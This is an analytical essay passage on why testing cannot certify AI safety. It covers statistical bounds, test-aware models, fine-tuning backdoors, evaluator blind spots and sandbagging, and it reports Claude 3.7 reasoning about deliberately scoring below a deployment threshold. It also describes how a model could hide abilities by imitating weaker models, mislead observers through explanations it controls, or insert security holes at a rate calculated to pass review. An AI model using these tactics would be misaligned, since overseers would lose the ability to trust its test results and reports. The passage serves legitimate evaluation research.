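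Very little of this carries over to faults. The assumption behind AI evaluation is about faults, and "the model has F, and nobody ever detects F" is not another fault, because it describes both the model and everyone who examines it. The proof depends on substituting that statement at step 4, which the assumption doesn't allow. Nor does the statement imply that F is hard to find, since F could be as easy to test for as sycophancy, in a model that nobody tested.

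The word "ever" also matters, because a second auditor can easily discover that a model has a fault and that the first auditor missed it. OpenAI, for example, knows that its own launch tests for GPT-4o missed a fault. Dorothy Edgington's response to the proof extends this idea to possible situations. A person in one situation can know what is true in another, so someone in a merely possible situation might know that in the actual one q is true and nobody knows it. Williamson objects that it is hard to see how such a person could think about exactly our world.

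Other philosophers restrict the principle in step 1. Neil Tennant limits it to statements that someone could know without contradiction, which excludes u. Michael Dummett limits it to basic statements, which excludes "A and B" statements generally. Critics reply that the only reason for these restrictions is to escape the proof. Williamson has also built a more complicated statement that appears to pass Tennant's test and still produces a contradiction, though Tennant disputes that it passes. Jonathan Kvanvig, in *Restriction strategies for knowability*, calls a common theme among the responses a "non-starter".

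Fan's restriction, the newest, limits the principle to propositions that a finite mind could hold as candidates for knowledge. Nobody can coherently hold "p, and nobody knows that p" as such a candidate, so the principle doesn't cover it, even though people can understand it. This restriction blocks the proof. But Fan also counts a claim about an event that left no trace as both a proper candidate for knowledge and unknowable. If such a claim is true, it seems to be a counterexample to the restricted principle.

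For AI evaluation, a restriction to faults is easier to justify than these restrictions, because developers were never interested in the other truths. But the restricted claim could escape the Church-Fitch proof and still be false. Tennant distinguishes unknowability that comes from logic alone from a more substantial kind that comes from the subject matter. The fault triggered by a factorisation would be hard to find for reasons of the second kind, which do not depend on the Church-Fitch proof.

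The proof does become relevant to an organisation that treats being unaware of a risk as a risk in its own right. The closest existing work to the AI case is *The Epistemic Risk of Risk* (Assa, 2026), which studies financial and other institutions. Assa shows that two principles that sound like good management, if applied together without limits, lead to the absurd result that an institution already knows all its risks. The first is that an institution's ignorance of a real risk is itself relevant to risk. The second is that the institution should be able to come to know every real risk that matters to its decisions. Assa's remedy is to separate claims about risks from claims about what the institution knows, and to give the latter to an audit layer. An AI developer could do the same by listing the faults it has found separately from the gaps in its testing.

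### Whether the fault is in the model at all

The argument so far has treated a fault as a property of the model itself. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this assumption in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They argue that whether a model's output does harm depends largely on who uses it and how, so most questions about safety have no answer until someone specifies the setting.

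Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment. In small tests, they found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. But the email may say only that a project has an urgent deadline and that the details are attached. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model has no access to. To refuse every request for a phishing email, a model would have to refuse to write emails at all. Disinformation works similarly, since a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

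They limit the claim mainly to misuse, and think it applies less strongly to accidents, bias and other failures. They also grant exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. In reply, Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the wider system or the setting. That is sensible, but it is a point about where to put safeguards, and putting one on a model does not imply that the harm is a property of the model.

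The disagreement shrinks if one separates what a model does from the harm that results. The weights determine how likely the model is to give each reply to each input, wherever it runs. If a model inserts security holes whenever a certain phrase appears, that fault is in the weights even if nobody ever uses the phrase. The ability to write a persuasive email is in the weights too, but the harm of phishing also requires a criminal, a malicious attachment and a victim. Whether a property is harmful therefore depends on who uses the model and who is affected, as well as on the weights.

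Some harms appear only when a model has particular tools or interacts with other models. GPT-4 Turbo became far better at exploiting memory bugs when it had better scaffolding, even though its weights were the same. Similarly, a model might set fair prices for a shop while rival shops use something else, but if they all adopt the same model, the copies might settle on high prices without communicating. Testing one copy on its own wouldn't show this.

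Tendencies also depend on the setting. *EigenBench* (2025), a method for comparing how well models' behaviour fits a set of values, scored five language models under each of five instructions, which assigned a persona, such as a utilitarian or a Taoist, or none. The instruction accounted for 79% of the variation in the scores and the choice of model for 21%. The researchers take the 21% as evidence that models have dispositions that persist across prompts. The split must depend on which personas they chose, since five similar ones would have increased the models' share.

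Evaluators can respond by testing more than the model itself. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) describes two natural boundaries for the thing under test. An evaluator can test the bare model and treat instructions and tool results as inputs. Or the evaluator can test the deployed system, including its instructions, scaffolding and tools, so that changing any of these produces a different system. Mahran leaves the choice to the study's designer. Testing the deployed system makes more harms detectable, but the results apply only to that system, which a customer can change the next day by connecting a new tool.

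Testing the model alone can still reveal part of a harm that depends on the setting. It can show that the model writes convincing emails, and how much better they are than what a criminal could get elsewhere, but not how many criminals will want them or whether email scanners will catch them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think that red teams should find out what new things the best models let attackers do, so that others can prepare defences. They don't think red teams should try to establish whether people can misuse a model, because "the answer is always yes". They add that developers have little incentive to look hard for misuse that they couldn't prevent.

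If every useful ability can be misused, then defining "fault" to include any ability somebody could misuse makes every useful model faulty, and detection becomes trivial. To ask a sensible question about detection, an evaluator has to name either a harmful output or a setting in which an ordinary output does harm.

The two kinds of harm also escape detection for different reasons. When a fault depends only on the weights, all the evidence exists as soon as training ends, and the difficulty is finding it. When a harm depends on a tool that nobody has built yet, or on millions of people changing their habits, even someone who understood the weights perfectly would lack some of the facts. Narayanan and Kapoor mention one such harm that has already happened. Because AI could have produced any picture or video, people can no longer tell that one is authentic because it looks realistic, and everybody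 has to judge what they see online more carefully. No single model caused this change, and every model that contributed to it could have passed its tests.

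## What passing a finite set of tests can show

Statistics gives the least controversial account of how much a tester learns about a model if it behaves well in 3,000 test conversations.

### Three divided by the number of tests

Let p be the share of conversations in which the model fails. If a tester picks n conversations at random from the kind customers will have, the model passes all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and it is lower when p is higher. Statisticians therefore call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n conversations without a failure. After 3,000 such conversations, the bound is one in a thousand.

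If a model passes n independent, randomly drawn tests without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence and 4.6/n at 99%. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% therefore takes only about 50% more tests for the same bound, while lowering the bound tenfold at either confidence level takes ten times as many.

A fault that appears once in a billion uses has a 99.9% chance of going undetected in a million random tests. If people use the model a billion times a day, the fault will appear about once a day. A million clean tests can't rule this out, because they only bound the failure rate at three in a million, which would allow 3,000 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take three billion clean tests. These numbers are realistic. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), evaluation sets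 typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day.

How much an occasional failure matters depends on the kind of failure. A single working recipe for a pathogen might be a catastrophe, while one flattering reply a day is nothing to worry about.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the tests are a random sample of future use and that the tester recognises every failure. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o with real users came fairly close to meeting the first condition but failed the second, because it measured users' approval. Red-teamers look for the worst inputs instead of sampling at random, so if they find no failures, that may well be better evidence than a random sample with no failures. But nobody can convert their result into a failure rate without knowing how their attacks compare with future ones.

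### Extrapolating from near-failures

Recording only whether a model passed each test discards information. A model's replies to the same request vary, so a model that refused a dangerous request may have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of answering it. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability and use it to forecast failures in samples much larger than the one they tested.

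Suppose the worst query in a hundred has a one-in-a-million (10^−6) chance of producing the harmful reply, and the worst in a thousand has a one-in-ten-thousand (10^−4) chance. The exponent shrank by a third when the sample grew tenfold, and the method assumes that each further tenfold increase will shrink it by another third. The worst query in 10,000 should then have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 60. In practice, the researchers fit a line through the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it. They justify this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods.

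A tester who can see a model's probabilities can calculate its chance of producing a particular harmful sentence by multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's successive tokens. This measures even a one-in-a-million chance without a million attempts.

The researchers tried this on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000, and 72% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to the whole sample instead of its extreme end. The researchers also found that the total risk can be high even when no single query is very dangerous, because an attacker can keep trying queries that each have a small chance of succeeding.

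This improves on counting passes, and it could warn a developer about a failure nobody has seen. But it assumes that the test queries come from the same source as later ones, and attackers change their queries when the old ones fail. It also assumes that the pattern among the worst queries continues beyond the sample. The researchers checked this at up to about a thousand times the sample size, and billions of queries would require a longer extrapolation. Finally, the method needs near-failures to extrapolate from. If a model misbehaves only when it reads a secret phrase, queries without the phrase may give no sign of the problem.

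### Grue emeralds and quus

All of these methods rely on future cases resembling past ones. In 1955 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman used an invented word, "grue", to show that this assumption does little to determine which predictions to make. An object is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain date, say 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two claims imply different colours for the emeralds that miners will dig up in 2030.

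Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" does not show that the word is artificial, because whether a definition needs a date depends on which words one starts with. People who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green". Goodman thought that people rightly prefer "green" because it has a long record of successful use in predictions. Many philosophers have found this justification rather thin.

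Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein contains a similar puzzle about following rules. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57, and now calculates that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise, so the right answer was 5. All the person's earlier sums fit both rules. Kripke's sceptic goes further than Goodman and argues that nothing about the person, including their thoughts and dispositions, makes it true that they meant one rule rather than the other.

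An evaluator can ignore most of Kripke's puzzle, because any harm could come only from the model's replies, even if it is unclear which rule the model "means" to follow. But the evaluator has seen only some of those replies, so Goodman's problem remains.

### Arvan's argument and the replies to it

The philosopher Marcus Arvan has applied these puzzles to language models in the journal AI & Society. He gives a popular version in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Arvan, 2025), an opinion article in Scientific American. He compares a model that tells people the truth with one that tells them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then lies to get what it wants. Both models fit the same data until that moment. That date has passed, but any later date would work as well. Since there are infinitely many such alternatives, Arvan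 concludes that no research can establish that a model is safe until it is too late. He includes interpretability research in this conclusion, arguing that researchers can study a model's internals in only a tiny share of the situations it might meet.

The academic version of the argument has a stronger conclusion, that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment because so many more misaligned functions fit the evidence. This doesn't follow, because infinitely many possibilities can have a small total probability. Suppose someone initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to the model always being truthful, 1/4 to its first lie coming on day one, 1/8 to day two, and so on. These add up to 1. Ten days without a lie rule out ten of the alternatives. Infinitely many remain, but their initial probabilities total only 1/2,048, so the probability that the model is always truthful is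 now over 99.9%.

The result of that calculation depended heavily on the starting probabilities, and someone else might choose different ones. The example was also easier than most because each alternative was tied to a date, so waiting eliminated some of them. If someone instead gives a 10% chance to the model lying only once it controls critical infrastructure, and 90% to its never lying, both hypotheses predict truthful answers in every test in which the model doesn't appear to have such control. A million of these tests would leave the 10% unchanged. Arvan is right that nobody has tested a model with real power over humanity, and that simulating the situation may not be good enough.

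No journal seems to have published a reply to Arvan's paper, but people have answered arguments of the same form. The obvious reply is that the argument proves too much. A bridge that has stood for fifty years also fits the theory that it will collapse next week, and a friend's record of honesty fits the theory that they would lie for enough money. If endless rival theories make knowledge impossible, then nobody knows anything about bridges or friends either. *Counting arguments and AI* makes the same objection to a different argument that counts possibilities, on the grounds that it would seem to rule out a phone's autocorrect.

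*Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, a question on the forum LessWrong, points out that every observation of gravity so far also fits theories in which gravity stops next year, or the year after. The questioner thinks people can safely prefer the simplest theory of nature, but not of a language model, because its learning algorithm can have complicated and unintended consequences. Seth Herd replies that permanent alignment is impossible only in the sense that anything permanent is, and that alignment might not fail until long after the heat death of the universe.

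I think the bridge reply succeeds against the claim to have *proved* that alignment is impossible.

 

Engineers trust a bridge after a load test partly because they also know the mechanics of steel, have the records of thousands of similar bridges, and can see no way for a girder to behave differently depending on the date. AI developers likewise have evidence beyond the tests of one model, including how they trained it and how earlier models turned out. Whether that evidence is good enough is an open question, and counting the hypotheses that fit the test results doesn't answer it.

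Arvan offers two grounds for treating AI differently. The first is that a model has an enormous number of adjustable weights and could meet an unlimited variety of prompts and situations. This is fairly weak, since people also have complicated brains and meet an unlimited variety of situations. The second is that models can reason strategically. They sometimes detect that they are being tested, and a model with bad aims would do best to hide them. This is a much better reason, because a bridge can't change how it behaves during an inspection. But it depends on what training produces, so it justifies worry about some models without proving that evaluation must fail for all of them.

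Arvan accepts that people, like AI models, can hide their aims. On this view, societies keep people in line through police, armies and social pressure, without verifying their motives, and would have to do the same with AI.

A commenter on the LessWrong question points out that engineers have tools besides testing. In 1994 Intel spent $475 million on a recall because its Pentium chip sometimes divided numbers wrongly. There were too many possible divisions to test, as with the cases for Dijkstra's multiplier. Intel turned to formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a design, and according to the commenter it had no other major recall over a design mistake for the next 30 years. The argument from infinite alternatives would have implied that this was hopeless. But division, unlike harmless conversation, has agreed right answers, and the commenter grants that a reliable method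 for a superhuman AI would be far harder to develop.

### When the model can recognise the test

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns the worry about models that recognise tests into a theorem. It has three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes the model's behaviour in only a finite set of interactions.
- The possible models include some whose behaviour depends on a signal correlated with being tested.
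- Two of the possible models behave identically in every interaction the evaluation covers, and differently in some that it doesn't.

The conclusion is that no test of this kind can tell those two models apart.

The probability of a transcript depends on how likely the evaluator is to send each message, how likely the model is to give each reply, and which signals the model might pick up during a test. The evaluator and the signals are the same for both models, and by the third assumption the probabilities of the replies are too. Each transcript therefore has the same probability under both models, and any verdict based on the transcripts does too. For example, a test that passes the sound model 99% of the time also passes the other model 99% of the time.

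The third assumption contains nearly all of the conclusion, and the proof doesn't need the second, since it would also hold for a model that has a rare trigger and can't recognise tests. So the theorem logically adds little to the fact that tests are finite. Evaluation awareness matters because it undermines the 3/n rule, which means finite testing can miss common failures as well as rare ones. If a model misbehaved in half of all real conversations, a few chosen at random would normally expose it. But a model that can recognise tests can misbehave that often and still pass a million of them, and running more tests of the same kind won't help.

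Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how differently a model can behave in tests and in real use. A model can respond to being tested only through what it observes. Let I be the mutual information between the model's observations and its setting (test or real use), with both settings equally likely beforehand. This ranges from 0, if the observations reveal nothing about the setting, to about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), if they fully reveal it. The probability of any given behaviour can differ between the two settings by at most √(2I).

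For example, suppose the only clue is a phrase that occurs in 60% of tests and 40% of real conversations. Then I is about 0.02, and the failure rates in tests and real use differ by at most 20 percentage points. Combined with the 3/n rule, this means the failure rate in real use is at most 3/n + √(2I). After a million clean tests, the first term is three in a million, but the second is still 20%. Reducing the second term to one in a million would require a value of I no greater than 5 × 10^−13, so the tests would have to be almost perfectly indistinguishable from real use.

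That is a worst case, and the phrase that appears in 60% of tests wouldn't help a model much. A model that misbehaved whenever the phrase was missing would do so in 40% of tests, and the evaluators would notice at once. To pass, a model has to limit its misbehaviour to situations that the tests hardly ever include.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that must cross a ten-by-ten grid without stepping in lava. In the tests, visible guardrails always surround the bridge over the lava. In deployment the guardrails are present only half the time, though the lava is just as deadly. One agent avoids the lava with or without guardrails. Another takes the safe path when it sees plenty of guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Over 100,000 test runs each, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the other 0.008%. In deployment the careful agent failed 0.024% of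 the time and the other 48.4%.

Since Santos-Grueiro designed both agents, the simulation shows only that such a gap is possible. To answer the possible objection that training favours simple solutions, and that "behave well" is simpler than "behave well when tested", Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model on about 1,500 examples to print one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced deployment. The model learned to do this perfectly, but it was taught the switch directly, so the result is weak evidence about whether ordinary training would produce one. When the instructions had the same meaning in different words, the model printed the correct label only 15.9% of the time, and mostly printed no valid label.

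Santos-Grueiro suggests adding evidence from models' internals, which might differ even when their behaviour matches. Santos-Grueiro doesn't conclude that testing is useless or that well-behaved models are deceptive.

### Identical outputs, different futures

Even a model's replies to every possible input would show an evaluator only how it behaves with its current weights. Those weights change when developers update the model or customers train copies on their own data (fine-tuning). *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, ICML 2026) proves that two models can give identical outputs on every input and still respond very differently to one further training step.

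In a training step, software measures the model's error on some examples and moves each weight in the direction that reduces that error. How far a weight moves depends on the other weights, so two models with identical outputs can respond differently to the same training. For example, a toy model with two weights multiplies its input by the first and then by the second. It returns the input unchanged whether its weights are 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1, so no test of outputs can distinguish the two versions. Both are then given a training step on the input 1 that lowers each weight by 0.01 times the other weight. The first version's weights both become 0.99, and its output falls from 1 to about 0.98. The second version's weights become 9.999 and 0, and its output falls from 1 to 0.

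Bakman and colleagues do the same with whole layers of a network. They multiply one layer by a matrix and the next by its inverse, so the two changes cancel and the outputs stay the same. They show that, under mild conditions, someone can choose the matrix so that a single training step on any given data, however harmless, makes the network give a chosen forbidden answer to a chosen input. So even someone with unlimited black-box access can't certify that a model will remain safe after an update. Larger networks can hide more forbidden answers this way. In a short outline of the work, Bakman and colleagues put the number at up to one fewer than the number of units in the hidden layer.

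They also built language models that behave like this. The table shows their results for a version of Meta's Llama with three billion weights. The harmless step used 32 examples of general instruction-following.

| | Ordinary model, before → after | Fragile model, before → after | Fragile model after a step on maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies to harmful requests (AdvBench) | 97.5% → 97.3% | 95.4% → 8.5% | 92.3% |
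| Correct answers to trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 58.8% → 58.2% | 54.9% → 6.2% | 54.9% |
| Score for revealing information it should have forgotten | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 0 |

Before the step, the fragile model behaved much like the ordinary one. Afterwards it answered most of the harmful requests, gave false answers to trivia questions and revealed the supposedly forgotten information. A step on different examples from the same collection also triggered the change, but a step on maths problems barely did. When the researchers made the steps ten times smaller, they couldn't produce a model that both passed the tests beforehand and turned harmful afterwards.

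The experiments are weaker than the theorem in one respect. The fragile language models don't match the ordinary ones on every input, so a thorough enough set of tests might tell them apart. Bakman and colleagues reply that whoever builds a fragile model can train it to pass any fixed set of tests. They built their fragile models deliberately and leave open whether ordinary training ever produces models that fragile.

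The result also qualifies the earlier conclusion that a difference in weights is not a fault if it never affects an output. Fine-tuning is one of the ways people use models, so a model that turns harmful after a harmless update has a fault, even if its outputs before the update are perfect. A developer can test each of its own updates before release. But if it publishes the weights, other people will make updates it never sees, and its tests of the original can't guarantee what those versions will do.

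## What an evaluator cannot tell apart

The 3/n rule holds only if the tester recognises every failure. A tester who can't spot a certain kind of security hole could pass 3,000 programs from a coding model even if every one of them contained one.

### The oracle problem

Software engineers use the term "test oracle" for whatever decides whether a program's output is right. It may be a formal specification, an earlier version of the program or, when nothing better exists, a person. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues call an oracle sound if every output it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts every right output. Engineers have good methods for generating test inputs automatically, but these are of little use if nobody can judge the outputs.

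In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called a program "non-testable" if it has no oracle (a means of checking whether its output is correct), or if working out the right answer is too difficult in practice. Such programs are common, because people often write a program to find an answer they don't already have. Evaluators face the same difficulty whenever a language model does work they couldn't do themselves.

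Even the expert solutions used to grade a model can be wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics and compared their answers with solutions from the experts who contributed the problems. With access to the web, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49. Graders had at first marked several of those 49 answers wrong, but in each case the experts rechecked their own solution and found a subtle error in it. They rechecked because the model's answers differed from theirs, so an answer that repeated an expert's mistake would have passed.

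Language models increasingly do the judging too. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of this work, describes models that write an oracle for a program or act as the oracle themselves. This makes judging cheaper, but AI judges also fail to detect some faults.

### Four programs

Mahran's theory, from October 2026, describes how an evaluator's blind spots affect a test. Mahran assumes that an agent's response to an input depends only on what the agent perceives of it, so an agent must respond in the same way to two inputs that look the same to it. This applies to evaluators as well as models, since a verdict is also a response. Each agent in effect sorts all possible inputs into classes whose members it can't tell apart.

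Take a world with only four inputs, which are short computer programs:

- A works and is secure.
- B works but has a security hole.
- C crashes but is secure.
- D crashes and has a security hole.

The evaluator can run programs but can't spot security holes, so it can't tell A from B or C from D. It gives models a test that Mahran calls the echo test. It sends a program, asks for one just like it, and accepts any reply it can't distinguish from the original. If it sends A, for example, it accepts either A or B.

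The table shows how three models might do.

| Model | Programs it can't tell apart | Replies to A, B, C, D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices crashes and holes | None | A, A, C, C | Passes all four |
| Notices only crashes | A and B; C and D | A, A, C, C | Passes all four |
| Notices only holes | A and C; B and D | A, B, A, B | Fails on C and D |

The model that detects everything can give the same replies as the one that detects only crashes, so the evaluator can't tell them apart. The model that detects only holes must fail, even though it detects something the evaluator misses. It has to give the same reply to A and C, and the evaluator doesn't accept any single reply for both.

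The same reasoning works for any number of inputs. If a model separates every pair of inputs that the evaluator separates, each of the model's classes lies inside one of the evaluator's classes. The model can therefore identify which of the evaluator's classes an input belongs to and give one acceptable reply for that whole class. But if the model does not separate two inputs that the evaluator separates, it gives both the same reply and fails on at least one.

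Guessing doesn't help the weaker model much. If it can't tell A from C and replies A with probability p and C otherwise, it passes both tests with probability p(1 − p), which is at most a quarter. If the evaluator repeats each test ten times, the chance of passing them all is less than one in a million.

### A floor without a ceiling

A model that passes the echo test on every input must be able to distinguish everything the evaluator can. It may distinguish much more, and the evaluator would never know. Mahran also proves that no other test the evaluator can grade would reveal more about what the model can distinguish. Harder questions therefore don't help if the evaluator still can't see the relevant difference in the answers, though an evaluator that can distinguish more might help.

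An evaluator can't tell from its results whether it is missing a harmful property. If it can't recognize security holes, it gets the same clean results from a model that inserts them as from one that avoids them. Asking the evaluator what it can't see doesn't help either, because its answer also depends only on what it perceives.

Barnett and Thiergart also conclude that tests can show only a minimum level of ability, but for a different reason. They stress that evaluators may have failed to draw out an ability, and have no principled way to know when they have drawn out as much as possible. A model that narrowly fails at each part of a dangerous task might still manage the whole task after learning the missing parts from material in its prompt. GPT-4 Turbo's improvement on memory bugs with better scaffolding fits their explanation much better than Mahran's, because the testers could easily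 recognise a successful attack.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If the model hasn't shown what it can do, evaluators should put more effort into prompts, tools and training. If it has shown something they failed to recognise, they need better judges. An evaluation can easily have both problems, and fixing one doesn't fix the other.

### Sandbagging

In the cases so far, the evaluator simply couldn't see the model's extra abilities. A model can also sandbag, which means showing less ability in a test than it has. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) reproduces reasoning that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 wrote during a biology test. The model read in the test's documentation that a high score would prevent its deployment, so it planned to get enough answers wrong to stay under the 50% threshold. It then decided that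 this was probably a test of its ethics, and submitted the correct answers.

Sandbagging doesn't require this kind of reasoning, or any intention. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. A model that followed an equally mechanical rule would mislead its evaluators just as badly.

A model can also underperform on safety work itself. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes this from hiding a dangerous ability, and gives the example of a model that scans code for security holes but leaves the hard-to-find ones out of its report. The overseer, which may be a person or a weaker model, usually has no list of the real holes to check the report against, so the model looks like a competent reviewer that found the obvious problems.

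Mahran's result on sandbagging holds no matter how discerning the evaluator is. If a model can distinguish any two inputs that a weaker model can distinguish, it can give the weaker model's reply to every input. When it does, every test produces the same transcript for both models, so an evaluator who sees only behaviour cannot tell them apart.

The hidden ability can do harm only if the imitation stops, either on an input that the evaluator never tried or after someone changes the weights. If the imitation is perfect on every input an evaluator can try, even a better judge won't find anything wrong with the replies. Adding noise to the weights or training the model further may expose the hidden ability, because either change produces a different model, whose imitation may fail.

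Treating poor performance as a sign of sandbagging can lead an evaluator to accuse the wrong model. In the example of the four programs, the model that notices only holes fails honestly, while the one that notices everything can pass as the evaluator's equal and hide what it knows about security. A detector that flagged every failure would catch the first model and miss the second. Anyone testing a sandbagging detector therefore needs to try it on honest models too, as *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) did. Mahran adds that some of these should be weak models that perform at the level the sandbaggers pretend to have.

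### When another observer helps

Suppose the evaluator brings in a colleague who can read code for security holes but can't run it. The colleague confuses A with C and B with D. Neither can tell all four programs apart alone, but together they can. A third reviewer who also only runs programs would add nothing. An added observer helps the group distinguish more only if they can tell apart some pair that all the others confuse, but they don't need to be a better judge overall.

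Programmers once hoped to get a similar benefit by having several teams write the same program independently and taking the majority answer. This works well if the teams' mistakes are independent. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested that assumption with 27 independently written versions of a program. Each version was very reliable, but across a million tests the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

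AI judges have the same weakness. A panel of k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r is equivalent to about k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39, which made nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole set. At that correlation, a thousand judges would be equivalent to about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a different panel of ten was equivalent to 3.5 independent judges, and that varying the judges' model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors.

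This may get worse as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models, acting as judge, marked a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test.

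These figures measure shared mistakes, which aren't quite the same as shared blind spots. Two judges may both see a difference and both draw the wrong conclusion from it. Voting can cancel out random errors even among judges who notice the same things, a benefit Mahran's theory doesn't cover, but it can't reveal a difference that none of the judges can see.

An observer is also less useful if the model controls what it sees. Suppose the colleague stops reading the code and relies on the model's written explanation of it. The model can describe B as secure, and nothing the first evaluator sees will contradict this. If the model describes C as working, running C will show that the description is false. Mahran proves more generally that if the evaluator compares all its sources of information, the model can hide exactly those differences that only the source it controls would have shown. A log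 that the model can't write to is therefore more useful than a longer explanation from the model.

A probe that reads a model's activations is another observer with the same limitation. If it gives different readings for A and B, the model's internal states must differ, but the same reading for both could mean that either the model or the probe fails to distinguish them. So if a probe finds no sign that a model recognises security holes, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't recognise them, unless the probe loses none of the relevant information.

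### How far the theory applies to real models

Language models fit one half of the theory poorly. A model that can repeat its prompt word for word passes every echo test, even if it understands none of the program. Mahran accepts this and counts any such model as separating every input from every other. Separating inputs is necessary for competence, because a model that couldn't tell secure programs from insecure ones couldn't sort them correctly, but it isn't sufficient. For language models, an evaluator therefore learns very little from the floor, and the missing ceiling is what matters for safety.

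Even the lower bound is guaranteed only if the evaluator tries both prompts in any pair that the model confuses. No evaluator could try all 10^5000 possible prompts, so in practice a pass is evidence only about the prompts the evaluation covers.

The theory also treats perception as all or nothing. Real evaluators often have a small chance of noticing a flaw in any one sample, which can add up over many samples. A reviewer who catches only 1% of a certain kind of security hole, and never raises a false alarm, has a 95% chance of catching at least one in 300 insecure programs. This assumes that each program gives the reviewer an independent chance. If instead 1% of the holes are easy to see and the rest are invisible, the reviewer will never catch a model that avoids the easy ones.

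Blind spots aren't necessarily permanent either. The physicists who had made errors in their own solutions could find them once a model's answer disagreed. In Mahran's terms, seeing two solutions side by side is a new input, and someone who can't tell them apart one at a time may be able to when they are together. Evaluators can use disagreement between models to decide where to look harder, provided at least one of the models reports what it detects.

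Mahran's proof shows that a suitable set of replies exists, but not that the model could find it. To pass as a weaker model, it must be able to predict that model's behavior, including its mistakes, and have enough computing power to reproduce it. To pass as the evaluator's equal, it needs information about what the evaluator can and can't see. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how many real models could sandbag this well.

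Small models seem to be bad at underperforming on purpose. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) borrows an idea from tests for faked memory loss. Someone who knows none of the answers on a multiple-choice test should score about the same as someone guessing, and someone who scores far below that probably knows the right answers and is avoiding them. Cacioli told three small models to underperform on questions with ten options. None scored significantly below the 10% expected from guessing, and two mostly ignored the instruction.

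The third, a version of Llama with eight billion weights, did score lower than usual, but mainly by choosing options E and F 58% of the time. On physics questions where E was correct, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points. Comparing these answers with the model's honest ones would have revealed the sandbagging immediately. But an evaluator facing a real sandbagger may have no honest answers for comparison, and models sometimes favour certain positions even when they are not sandbagging. More capable models may also be better at following instructions to underperform.

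Mahran points out that imperfect imitation doesn't prove concealment, because any odd pattern of answers could come from an honest model with those weaknesses. To conclude that a model is sandbagging, an evaluator needs some independent idea of what an honest model's weaknesses look like.

### A game in which some harms go unnoticed

Mahran's theory describes what a model could hide. Kovařík and colleagues use game theory to study how a model with bad aims would behave if it acted strategically. Their games are deliberately simple illustrations.

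In one example, a company runs a coding model on 1,000 tests, releases it only if every program looks secure, and then uses it 10,000 times. The company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has bad aims. A model with bad aims gains one point for each insecure program it writes after release, and nothing for a secure one. It can't tell tests from real use, so it has to pick a single probability p of writing an insecure program in both.

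The model passes with probability (1 − p)^1000 and, if it passes, earns an average of 10,000p points. The product is largest when p is 1/1,001. At that rate the model has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes it inserts about ten security holes in 10,000 uses. Testing still does some good, because a pass lowers the company's suspicion from 50% to about 27%, and the risk of detection makes even a badly motivated model write secure code nearly all the time.

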